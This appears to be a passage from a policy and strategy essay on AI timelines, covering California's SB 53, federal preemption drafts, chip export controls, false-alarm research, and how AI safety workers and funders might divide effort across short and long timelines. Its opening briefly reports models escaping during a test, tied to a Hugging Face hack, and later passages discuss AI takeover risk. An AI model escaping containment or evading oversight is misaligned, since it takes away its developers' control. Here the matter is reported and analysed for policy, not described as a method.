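Problems in SB 53's first year suggest that the law does too little. Its reporting rules did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face hack, though the company did so anyway. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how a coalition of state attorneys general then demanded information from the company, relying on consumer-protection and privacy laws. A rule about testing models before release might not have helped either, because these models escaped during a test.

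In another dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Requiring companies to keep their own promises is not much of a burden, but it achieves little if the promises are vague.

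### The reaction in Washington

The federal government has been more hostile to state AI laws than most of the big AI companies have been lately. In December 2025 the Trump administration created a task force to challenge these laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws it considered onerous. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override them.

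This looks like the backlash Clark feared, but the drafts would impose stricter rules than the states have. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the House draft includes audits of the leading companies twice a year. The Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models. The administration's opposition to AI regulation also began before a governor had signed any of the three state laws, so those laws can't be its main cause.

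In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made such review voluntary, though five leading companies have agreements with a federal testing centre.

All this makes 2026 a poor year for judging how people would feel about strict rules if AI comes later. AI was improving quickly and its dangers were in the news, which is when strict rules are easiest to defend. If progress had stalled and nothing had gone wrong, the same rules would probably have had less support. The regret that Clark described would come only after some years like that.

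The value of even a cheap transparency law depends on when transformative AI arrives. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a dilemma for legislators. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave the public exposed. California's SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, but that takes time. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, the state will have published at most one annual summary of incidents, and legislators will have had little chance to use it. If it arrives in 2037, they could have ten summaries and have amended the law several times.

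### Policies that could backfire

Clark's examples help if timelines are short but have large downsides if they are long. Some policies might also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Export controls on AI chips are the best-known candidate. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls should slow Chinese AI at first, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips and the state a reason to subsidise them.

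In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that by 2035 the controls may well have backfired, because China will have had 13 years to build up its own industry and may have overtaken the West. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls, but was focused on shorter timelines. He also notes that China may have invaded Taiwan by then, cutting the West off from its largest source of chips. A strong Chinese chip industry would matter even more in that case.

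The controls could leave China with less or more computing power, depending on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose, as an invented example, that they immediately cut China's computing power to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, but make it grow 20% faster each year than it would have without them. China catches up with where it would have been after about seven and a half years, in 2030, then pulls ahead. If the controls add only 10% a year, it catches up in 2037. An American official who wants China to have less computing power when transformative AI arrives would support the controls if they expected it to arrive before China caught up, and oppose them if they expected it later. Ord's median forecast is 2038, and he places a lot of probability both before and after each of these catch-up dates.

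Some evidence suggests that China is still short of computing power. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's estimates included three models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, all from American companies (two from xAI and one from OpenAI). This is what we would expect if the export controls were working, since without them Chinese companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could afford.

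But these estimates cover a few models, not each country's total, and American companies may simply have had more money to spend. It is also unclear how long any gap will last. Suppose China has a tenth of America's computing power. It would need more than twelve years to catch up if its total grew 20% a year relative to America's, but less than four if it doubled each year relative to America's.

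There is evidence for Ord's worry too. Chinese developers have adapted some of their models to run on chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company. Running a finished model is easier than training a new one, but the work gives Huawei customers and practical experience. And any shortage of chips hasn't left Chinese AI far behind. The Next Web reports the view of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, that open models, many of them Chinese, run only months behind the best closed ones. (He was arguing that America needs superior models, so he had a reason to stress how close they are.)

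This evidence doesn't show how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. China had already made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, so some of its progress would have happened anyway. The evidence is consistent with a short-run benefit but doesn't prove one. The long-run harm is plausible but can't be observed yet. Lifting the controls if AI comes later wouldn't fully undo that harm, because the factories would still be there.

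Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, makes a broader argument of this kind. He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had forecast AGI by 2027 and described a contest with China for global dominance. Kannegieter warned that leaders who think a decisive race will end within a few years can justify almost anything. They might nationalise AI companies, shut out foreign researchers or ban some large models, and if AI was really a decade away, they would have damaged the collaboration that could make it safer. His reasons for expecting slow progress look weak now, since he thought language models couldn't reason, but his warning doesn't depend on them. He also raises a risk that Clark left out, that people who believe a warning may respond by racing when the person who gave it wanted them to be careful.

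### What research on false alarms has found

Ord expects that the year named in a warning will often pass uneventfully, and that people will then dismiss whoever named it and the wider community they belong to. He thinks this will happen to some extent in 2027 because so many people heard of *AI 2027*. If it happens repeatedly, people working on catastrophic risks could lose much of their influence by 2035, just as AI that has developed more slowly is becoming dangerous.

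Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most thoroughly with tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three quarters of them are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, adjusting for other factors that affect casualties. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The natural explanation is that people who had lived through more false alarms were slower to take shelter, though the study did not measure how people responded to warnings.

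Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, report four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took protective action. Most had little idea of the rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they took shelter.

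These results conflict, and each method has a weakness. Areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't adjust for, such as how well people can see a tornado coming. Survey respondents may not do what they say. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015), an earlier survey, falls in between. It also found that people's impressions of the false-alarm rate didn't match the real one, but people in counties with higher real rates reported less protective action. False alarms probably do some harm, but probably less, and less consistently, than the fable suggests.

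*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment more directly relevant to how to word a warning. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led participants to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

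Research on tornado warnings applies only loosely to AI forecasts. People in Oklahoma may get several warnings a year from one official source and learn within the hour whether each was right. A forecast that AI will transform the world by 2028 comes from one group among many, takes years to check, and may not have a clear outcome even then. How the public reacts when the date passes will depend largely on what AI is doing by then. Few people will care that a scenario was a year or two early if AI is visibly taking over most office work by the end of 2027, but if it has stalled, they may stop listening to anyone who gave similar warnings.

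The swine flu scare of 1976 is a closer parallel, because a single forecast led to a national policy. After an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey, the American government set out to vaccinate the whole country. It had vaccinated more than 40 million people by December, when it stopped after reports of a paralysing illness among them. The pandemic never came. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ran from about 2% to 20%, but that the experts hadn't given politicians those figures. A warning can be reasonable at such odds, but politicians who know the odds may look harder for a response with smaller downsides if the threat doesn't appear, such as making the vaccine and storing it, which one adviser had suggested at the time. We can't tell from a single case how much the episode reduced trust in later health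 campaigns.

### The case for warning anyway

If a forecaster gives a 25% chance of transformative AI by some date and it doesn't arrive, her warning wasn't necessarily wrong, and in principle she should lose little credibility. Suppose she gives a 25% chance by the end of 2028, a sceptic gives 2%, and a minister thinks the two are equally likely to understand AI. If transformative AI doesn't arrive by then, the minister's confidence that she is the better guide should fall only from 50% to 43%. If it does, his confidence should rise to 93%. Based on her own estimate, she can expect to gain credibility on average. If she had said 95% and transformative AI didn't arrive, his confidence in her would fall to 5%.

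Real ministers don't calculate like this. Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If the minister remembers "AI by 2028" but forgets the 25%, he will judge her as if she had said 95%. She therefore has reason to repeat the probability whenever she gives the date, and to describe what she expects if AI comes late as well as what she fears if it comes early.

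Experts can also lose credibility by staying silent. If those who see a one in four chance of AI arriving in 2028 keep quiet to protect their reputations, and it does arrive then, they will lose the public's trust at the worst moment, and the public will have lost time to prepare. The risk of seeming alarmist also depends on the subject. Warnings that AI would become good at hacking have largely come true, so holding them back until 2026 to avoid that risk would have been a mistake.

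The value of a warning also depends on its audience. Ord thinks that the world at large prepares too little for an early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI safety may prepare too much for one. If he is right, a warning about the next three years is more useful in a finance ministry than at an AI safety conference, where most people have already heard it.

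## From how a field should divide its effort to what one person should do

To choose what to work on, a person needs to know how her field should divide its effort, what everyone else is doing, and what she is good at. Her work does less good where many people are already doing the same thing, just as a warning does less good where most people have already heard it.

### The best division for a whole field

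Suppose a field has a fixed amount of effort to divide between work that helps only if timelines are short and work that helps only if they are long. People tend to do the most useful things first, so extra effort on either kind of work adds less and less value. Cotton-Barratt's models represent this with a logarithm, so every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value.

He chose this curve because nobody knows how hard AI safety is. It might take a hundred years of one person's work or a hundred thousand. If the amount of work needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, going from 100 person-years to 1,000 adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

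Call the short world's share of the effort x and the credence in it p. Let k(S) and k(L) be the leverage in the short and long worlds, measured as if both received equal effort. The field's expected value is then

p × k(S) × ln(x) + (1 − p) × k(L) × ln(1 − x)

A little more effort on the short world adds p × k(S) / x, and a little more on the long world adds (1 − p) × k(L) / (1 − x). If one of these is larger, the field gains by moving effort towards it. At the best division they are equal, which gives

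x / (1 − x) = p × k(S) / ((1 − p) × k(L))

The right-hand side is the odds of the short world multiplied by the leverage ratio, so the best shares match the leverage-weighted distribution. With a credence of 25% and a ratio of three, the field should put half its effort into the short world. Weighting by leverage doubles that world's share, but it doesn't justify moving the other half of the effort there too.

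The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the ratio is ten instead of three, 77% of the effort should go into the short world under logarithmic returns. That rises to 92% under square-root returns, which diminish more slowly, and to 100% if returns don't diminish at all. Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithm was doing "quite a bit of work" in his own models.

### What one more person adds

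Now suppose that 70% of the effort already goes to the short world, when the best share is half. The next person adds about 0.7 (0.5 / 0.7) by working on the short world and about 1.7 (0.5 / 0.3) by working on the long world. She does about 2.3 times as much good on the long world, even though she accepts every step of the argument for weighting short timelines more heavily.

| Share of effort on the short world | Where the next person does more good | Effort wasted by the division |
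|---|---|---|
| 25% | Short world, 3 times as much | 13% |
| 50% | No difference | None |
| 70% | Long world, 2.3 times as much | 8% |
| 90% | Long world, 9 times as much | 40% |

The last column compares each field with a smaller one that divides its effort perfectly. A field with a 70/30 split does as much good as a field 8% smaller with the perfect split. A field can therefore be fairly wrong about the leverage ratio without losing much, but it loses a great deal if nearly everyone prepares for the same world. The 25% row shows a field that divides its effort in proportion to its credences and ignores leverage.

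Moving to a neglected area makes it less neglected. In a field of 1,000 people with 700 on the short world, the first person to switch does 2.3 times as much good as before. After 100 people have switched, the next one does 1.5 times as much, and after 200, switching brings no further gain. If all 700 act on the same analysis at once, nobody is left working on the short world. They would do better if each switched with a probability of two in seven, or if they told one another their plans. Someone who needs three years of retraining to fill a gap also has to guess whether the gap will still exist by then.

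### Work that others will do later

The argument so far has assumed that the field divides a single budget today. But if AI comes late, people will keep working on that scenario for years, so some of today's effort on it may be unnecessary.

Suppose the field does one unit of work a year, and AI arrives after three years in the short world and after twelve in the long one. If the field spends its first three years entirely on the short world, the short world gets three units of work and the long world still gets nine. With equal weights, one more unit on the short world would then be worth three times as much as one more on the long world. The field should therefore put everything into the short world now, even if it has equal leverage in both worlds, and turn to the long one if AI hasn't arrived after three years.

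A growing field has even more reason to leave later problems to people who join later. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which many people in AI safety come from, at 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, the community would do between two and seven times as much work in 2035 as in 2026.

This is a better argument for concentrating on short timelines than most people give, but it holds only if later work can replace work done now. In the example, the field should start on the long world today only if a unit of that work done now is worth more than three units done later. If it is worth six, the field should spend a quarter of today's effort on it. Work that compounds, such as founding a research field, can't wait, though a test for AI systems that don't exist yet probably can.

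In Cotton-Barratt's second model all work compounds, so 1% more now means 1% more at the end. The even split is right again, because the advantage of an early start never fades. He expected the truth to lie between his two models. So the even split is about right for long-world work that compounds, but gives too much to long-world work that could wait.

The distinction also affects whom a person should count when she judges how crowded an area of work is. If she is considering a project meant for long timelines that could be done just as well in 2031, she should count everyone who will be around to do it then. If she wants to found an institution that needs ten years to grow, she should count only the people who are starting now.

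### Counting neglect once

People who quote a leverage ratio don't always say whether it includes neglect. Suppose that leverage at equal effort is three times as high in the short world as in the long one, but only 30% of the field's effort goes to the short world. Then the next hour spent on the short world does 3 × (0.7 / 0.3), or seven, times as much good if that world comes true as an hour spent on the long world does if the long world comes true.

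A person choosing her own work needs the factor of seven, which already includes the 0.7 / 0.3 adjustment for how neglected short timelines are. She multiplies it by her odds of 1 to 3 that timelines are short and finds that short-timeline work does about 2.3 times as much expected good. If she then multiplies by 0.7 / 0.3 again, she gets 5.4, which is too high because it counts neglectedness twice.

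A planner setting the shares for the whole field should use the leverage figure of three. If he uses seven, the next hour's leverage, he gets weights of 1.75 and 0.75 and moves the field from 30% to 70%, which is as far from the best division, 50%, as it was before. After the move, the next hour's leverage is only about 1.3, and using that figure in the same way would move the field back to 30%.

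A ratio that favours work on early AI can be mostly due to how neglected that work is. Cotton-Barratt estimated that extra work on early AI was worth about 3.3 times as much as extra work on late AI, but this included a factor of ten for the additional effort that late AI would eventually receive. Without that factor, work on early AI would be worth a third as much as work on late AI. In his first model, extra work on the two would therefore become equally valuable once early AI was due to get about a third as much total effort as late AI. So someone can accept his estimate and still think early AI should get only a quarter of all the work.

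In a 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, Trevor Levin gives worlds in which the important decisions come before 2029 three times the leverage of worlds in which they come between 2029 and 2036. His two main reasons are that the earlier worlds are more neglected and that people can aim their work more precisely at the near future. Because the number already includes neglect, adding a separate bonus for it would count it twice. Levin says the number may be completely wrong, since it comes from "crudely repurposing" answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024. If respondents were thinking about the value of one more hour of work, the number also depends on how the field divided its effort in 2024, and many people in the field may have shifted their effort since.

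### Personal fit

Suppose a security engineer at an AI company and a seventeen-year-old who is good at mathematics agree about what the field needs, and both think there is a 25% chance that they are in the short world. The figures below, in units of good, are invented and assume that the field has divided its effort well.

| Person and work | If AI comes soon | If AI comes late | Expected good |
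|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, short-timeline work | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Engineer, long-timeline work | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Pupil, short-timeline work | 1 | 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Pupil, long-timeline work | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The engineer should work on short timelines and the pupil on long ones, which gives a total of 6.75, compared with about 3.6 if they swap. Neither is being inconsistent or has to persuade the other to change a forecast.

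Delaney thinks that people at the leading AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school pupils on longer ones, even if both groups have the same credences about timelines. Where people work matters as well as their age. Delaney expects governance work inside AI companies to matter even if AI comes very soon, and American policy work to matter on nearly any timeline. Policy work in China or in middle powers becomes more useful if there is more time.

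A person's fit for the work can matter more than how crowded it is. If 70% of a field's effort goes to the short world, an average newcomer should prefer the long world by a factor of 2.3. But someone who is three times as good at short-timeline work should stay in it, while people who would be nearly as good at something else should move. Cotton-Barratt reached a similar conclusion. In his models, neither early nor late AI came out ahead by several orders of magnitude, so he thought an unusually good opportunity in one would often beat a typical opportunity in the other.

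People can misjudge their own fit by looking at the group they belong to. In the discussion under his question *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, Kokotajlo suggested that "we" had more influence if AI came soon, partly because a later AI was more likely to come from Asia. A commenter told him it was time to "commit to a particular 'we'". The commenter argued that America might well lose influence over AI, but that Kokotajlo was such a small part of American AI that this was weak evidence about his own prospects. National income is a similarly poor guide to what one employee will earn, though a billionaire's fortune follows it more closely.

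Kokotajlo replied that his influence depended on his ideas reaching somebody who was building AI or deciding how to use it. In America, the chain of people between him and such a person was short. For example, his former boss lived in the same house as a leading OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo expected the chain to grow longer over time and more people to compete for the attention of those building AI or deciding how to use it.

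This is a fair reply, because a group's decline matters to a member who does most of his good through the group. It matters less to someone like the commenter, who hoped to contribute a new technical idea. The commenter also pointed out that Kokotajlo's influence might grow or change in kind, and it did. In 2020 he had no large public following, and nobody could have predicted from America's share of AI research that he would gain one five years later through *AI 2027*.

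### Forethought's three dates

Mia Taylor and William MacAskill's January 2026 note from Forethought is the most detailed recent attempt to say who should plan for which date. They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Most discussions of leverage are about how much a person can reduce the risk of AI taking over. Taylor and MacAskill add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. For example, reducing the risk by one percentage point does less good if a dictator would soon take over anyway.

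They each estimated how likely an excellent future would be in each scenario, assuming no AI takeover. They did this by multiplying four probabilities:

- that fewer than twenty people don't end up controlling nearly all the world's resources
- that the world avoids other catastrophes, such as pandemics and great-power war
- that enough power lies with people whose values are good, or would become so after careful reflection
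- that those people don't go badly wrong in reflecting on their values or in bargaining with others

| Scenario | Taylor's result | MacAskill's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027. The 2027 scenario loses value mainly because rapid progress makes it easier for a small group to seize power, and the 2045 scenario mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are more likely to be in the lead by then. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 in fact multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change her ranking of the scenarios.)

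By this estimate, someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario for the two to be equally valuable, leaving aside how likely each scenario is. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would exceed this ratio, and suggest that these people focus on the earlier date.

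Taylor and MacAskill give funders different advice. They think funders should aim at scenarios closer to 2035. If AI comes soon, they expect skilled people to be scarcer than money, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start projects and train staff. By 2035, funders could have built up their spending gradually. There might also be a period when funders could pay for AI researchers that had roughly human ability and were still under control, which would let them expand projects without recruiting anyone.

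Other people try to improve the future in ways that matter only if AI doesn't take over, such as preventing coups that rely on AI or helping societies reason better. Taylor and MacAskill think a takeover is less likely if AI comes late, so this work is more likely to matter then. For example, if the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% with early AI and 80% with late AI, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late scenario. Taylor and MacAskill don't know whether people could achieve a larger or smaller improvement with more time. They tentatively recommend that people doing this work plan for arrival dates more than ten years away, such as 2045.

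Taylor and MacAskill present this as a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They call many of their probabilities "illegible guesses". They first suspected that later was better, but changed their minds after thinking about China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short scenario first. They think the general point about the value of the future matters more than the numbers.

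That caution is justified. Taylor's results are several times MacAskill's, mostly because she gives good values a 57% chance in the 2027 scenario and he gives them 16%. Only the ratios between scenarios affect the advice, and theirs are fairly similar, but the two are colleagues who discussed the question together, so their estimates aren't independent. In the running example, suppose that the leverage ratio of three covers only the reduction in takeover risk. Dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5 lowers the short world's weight from 50% to between 40% and 44%, a modest change that is smaller than the effect of moving the credence by ten points.

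The end of 2027 was almost two years away when the note appeared, but it is about a year away in December 2026. Few new projects can finish in that time, so the advice to focus on the earliest date applies mainly to people who are already in a position to act.

### One career and many grants

Someone who learns that the field should divide its effort evenly between short and long timelines might divide her own week the same way, with two and a half days for each. This is the opposite of everyone working on the same scenario, but both mistakes treat a conclusion about the whole field as if it applied to each person in it.

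The logarithm describes returns to the field's total effort. One person in a field of a thousand hardly changes how much effort goes to short or long timelines, so her last hour of the week on short-timeline work does about as much good as her first. If short-timeline work is the better use of her first hour, it is usually the better use of the rest. People also improve with practice, which is another reason to specialise.

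If the engineer and the pupil each spend half their time on each kind of work, together they do 5.2 units of good instead of 6.75. That is almost a quarter less, and each also loses time switching. The field's effort is divided the same way in both cases, but when they split their time, the wrong person does half of each job.

Kokotajlo's own split in 2020 was reasonable for someone still working out his priorities, especially since he thought gaining knowledge was useful whenever AI came. A little time on a second subject can also be very valuable if few others could do the same work. For example, the engineer might spend a day a month teaching students about security, but she would do it because the teaching is valuable, not to match how the field divides its effort.

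Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises an interview in which Ord recommended that people specialise within a shared portfolio. Ord thinks governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is addressing each plausible period, but individuals needn't each hedge against every timeline. In his view, people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to spend ten years building an institution or rising to a position of influence shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. A specialist makes a mistake only if she treats her own date as certain and wants everyone else to plan for it too.

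A large funder is in a different position because its money changes how the field's support is divided. Suppose other funders provide 50 units, 40 for work that assumes short timelines and 10 for work that assumes long ones. A funder with another 50 units that wants an even split should give 10 to short-timelines work and 40 to long-timelines work. A donor with a single unit should give all of it to long-timelines work, unless she knows of an exceptional short-timelines project.

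Funders can also accept that most of their grants will fail. If a funder makes twenty independent grants, each with a 10% chance of a major success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. A person who spends her career on one such project has a 90% chance of seeing it fail.

But grants that all depend on the same timeline aren't independent. If those twenty projects are useful only when timelines are short, and the funder gives short timelines a 25% chance, the chance of at least one useful success falls to 22%. Grants to twenty organisations can look well diversified even if they all depend on the same assumption about timelines.

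Cotton-Barratt thought in 2015 that it was hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that would probably look like a waste of time afterwards. Someone might rightly give early AI a 1% chance and work on that scenario because of the leverage. If early AI didn't come, people would probably look back and think the chance had been nearly zero all along.

Ord warns people not to choose a plan just to minimise regret. Someone whose ten-year project becomes obsolete in its third year may feel like a "chump", but that doesn't show that she chose badly given what she knew. Ord is right if we judge her choice by the good she could expect to do, but she still bears the harm of a failed career alone, while the benefits of success go to everybody. A funder that wants people to take such risks can reduce that harm with multi-year grants and money for retraining if a project becomes pointless.

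### How the field divides its effort now

All of this advice depends on how much effort each timeline already gets, and people who know the field well disagree about it.

Ord suspects that people in AI safety may be betting on early AI, not just hedging against it, partly because he sees far more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones. He adds that the full portfolio is hard to know. Appeals are also weak evidence, since people tend to appeal for work they think is missing. We would expect many calls for short-timeline work before many people had moved to it.

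Levin is less worried. About 44% of the weight in his leverage-weighted figures falls before 2029, and he isn't sure that the field's actual division of effort is especially far from what those figures imply. He offers this as an impression, without a count.

Michael Dickens, replying to Ord's essay, thought the field still does too little to hedge against early AI. He thought too many people are trying to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, and too few are trying to delay powerful AI. The sooner AI comes, the less likely alignment researchers are to solve the problem in time.

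Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, also objects to how people study the problems that would remain even if alignment were solved, such as mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and serious moral error. He compares them to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and doesn't expect research to settle them in the next ten. Failure on any one of them could be catastrophic. He thinks people writing research agendas should at least say what happens if advanced AI arrives before these problems are solved. He would prefer to pause the development of the most advanced AI, though he doubts that a pause is achievable.

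One person who replied to Dickens also wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring one about. They did have some idea how to reduce the danger of power becoming concentrated in a few hands. Even if Dickens is right about what the field needs most, that person may be doing the right work.

Forethought's advice also counts against part of Dickens's complaint. If work on improving the future has the most leverage when AI comes late, people doing that work have reason to assume long timelines. He could still fairly ask them to state the assumption, since many may have made it without thinking about it.

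The three also seem to classify work by different standards. Ord is concerned about projects that take years to pay off, while Dickens asks whether research would solve its problem before AI arrives. A one-year study of AI welfare is quick by Ord's standard, but Dickens would say it belongs to a plan that needs long timelines.

Work that is useful on any timeline also makes it harder to count how much of a field's effort is for short timelines. Suppose that 30 of a field's 100 projects help only if AI comes soon, 30 help only if it comes late, and 40 help in both cases. The share of work for short timelines is 30% if we count only the dedicated projects, but 70% if we count every project that would help. Two people could therefore look at the same list and disagree about whether the field is betting on early AI. In this example, 70 projects help in each case, so neither case is neglected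 if both get equal weight.

Nobody seems to have published such a list. Delaney suggested it would be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. One of his readers proposed a table that roughly estimates the leverage of each type of work under each timeline. People could compare this table with a count of current work to find where leverage is high and effort is low. The count would have to cover staff and money separately, because Forethought expects them to be scarce at different times.

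It would also go out of date quickly. Ord wrote early in 2026, before the autumn's evidence of faster progress. Such news could raise the best share for the short world from half to two thirds, just as it raised the planner's weight. If the field had been perfectly divided before the news and nobody had changed jobs since, the next person would do twice as much good working on the short world as on the long one.

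Some people can decide without data on how the field is divided. If between 30% and 70% of the field is on short-timeline work, and the best share is half, then crowding changes the comparison by at most a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The pupil does almost five times as much good on long-timeline work, so no share in that range would change the answer. The engineer's advantage in short-timeline work is only 25%, so if 70% of the field is already doing it, long-timeline work is the better choice for her. She therefore has good reason to ask employers on both sides how many strong applicants they are turning away.

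## Decision rules that try to avoid these mistakes

Few people will estimate everything relevant to a choice about what to do next year, so several writers have proposed simpler rules. Trevor Levin works through the most detailed one in *Timelines to what?* (2026). His example is someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. Levin assumes that the degree would make her 40% more effective each year from when she finishes through 2036, after which the rest of her record will matter more. He also assumes that nothing else changes how effective she is.

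### Four answers to one question

Suppose her median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033, and she treats it as a deadline. Without the degree, she gets seven years of work at normal effectiveness. With it, she gets five years at 1.4 times normal effectiveness, which is equivalent to seven normal years, so the two options tie.

Levin then spreads the probability of AI's arrival over four-year periods, and the degree comes out barely ahead. The result depends on the earliest and latest dates, which a calculation using only the median ignores. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, she has lost two years of work for no gain. If it arrives after 2036, then by the end of that year she will have worked eight years at 1.4 times her normal effectiveness instead of ten at the normal level. That is worth 11.2 normal years instead of 10, a gain of 1.2.

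Levin next stops treating AI's arrival as a deadline. Some of the decisions that shape AI's effects have probably been made already, and others will come around the time that AI could first cause human extinction. If people survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use AI. Levin therefore estimates what share of the important decisions falls in each period, using figures from a conversation with Greenblatt: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later.

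If each percentage point of importance counts as one point, starting work at once scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. Both options do equally well after 2036, so those 40 points don't affect the choice. Levin calls this a more decisive win, though the degree leads by only 5%.

The change of measure matters a good deal. Levin gives Greenblatt's forecast for the full automation of AI research as about 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. If her work stopped counting at full automation, the degree would be the worse choice, because she would lose roughly 1.2 years' worth of work on average in the earlier half of cases and could never gain more than 1.2 in the later half.

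Finally, Levin adds leverage, giving work before 2029 three times as much as work from 2029 to 2036, and work after 2036 a third as much.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Share after leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Starting work now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63 because she misses the first period. The degree would have to double her effectiveness to match starting now. Levin concludes that it is better to "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose". He is on a four-year leave of absence from his own master's and says he probably won't go back.

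### Where the answer flips

The multipliers are the least certain part of the calculation, because Levin adapted them from an internal survey by the funder Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question. The calculation switches to favoring the degree when the multiplier for the years before 2029 falls to 1.2, since 15 × 1.2 + 45 = 63. So even a small advantage in leverage during the early years is enough to favor skipping the degree.

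The multiplier of one third for the years after 2036 doesn't affect her choice, because Levin assumes the degree has stopped helping by then. Even if the degree kept its full benefit after 2036 and those years had normal leverage, its total would rise by 16 points to 79, still below the alternative's 90.

The share of importance that falls before 2029 matters as much as the multiplier. In the next table, that share changes while the later periods stay in the same proportion to one another.

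| Share of importance before 2029 | She should skip the degree if the early multiplier is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 |
| 7.5% | 2.6 |
| 15% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 0.6 |
| 35% | 0.4 |

Levin published his figures in June 2026, before the autumn's evidence of faster progress. Some people already expected more to happen early. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in an interview with his colleague Zershaaneh Qureshi that Jack Clark put the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 60%. Someone who agrees might expect a third of the important decisions to be made before 2029. She should then skip the degree even if she has only half as much leverage in those years as later, so she doesn't need the argument from leverage.

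Levin's multiplier of three may also be too high for the person in his example. Forethought thought an advantage for short timelines was plausible mainly for experienced people who can do useful work immediately. A new graduate might spend much of 2027 and 2028 learning how a government office works. If she therefore had half as much leverage before 2029 as afterwards, the degree would score higher, by 63 to 52.5.

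She might also do useful work while she studies. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) rejects the idea that doctoral students only learn, and points to influential research that students published before finishing. In Levin's example, a student would need to do 60% as much useful work during the degree as in the job for the two options to be equally good. A research student might manage that, but it is a lot to expect from someone taking classes in public policy.

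Lawsen had made a similar calculation for a six-year PhD, using a public forecast from early 2023. He estimated that the delay would leave a career with 45% of its value, so the PhD would be worthwhile if it made the person a bit more than twice as effective. Todd objected that this treated every year before AI's arrival as equally valuable. He thought that if someone gave short, medium and long timelines a one-third probability each, the best division of effort might be 70%, 15% and 15%, which implies a leverage ratio of almost five. Lawsen replied that he had left out considerations on the other side too. For example, the years lost by starting late are a person's most junior ones, and work done just before AI arrives benefits from a clearer picture of it.

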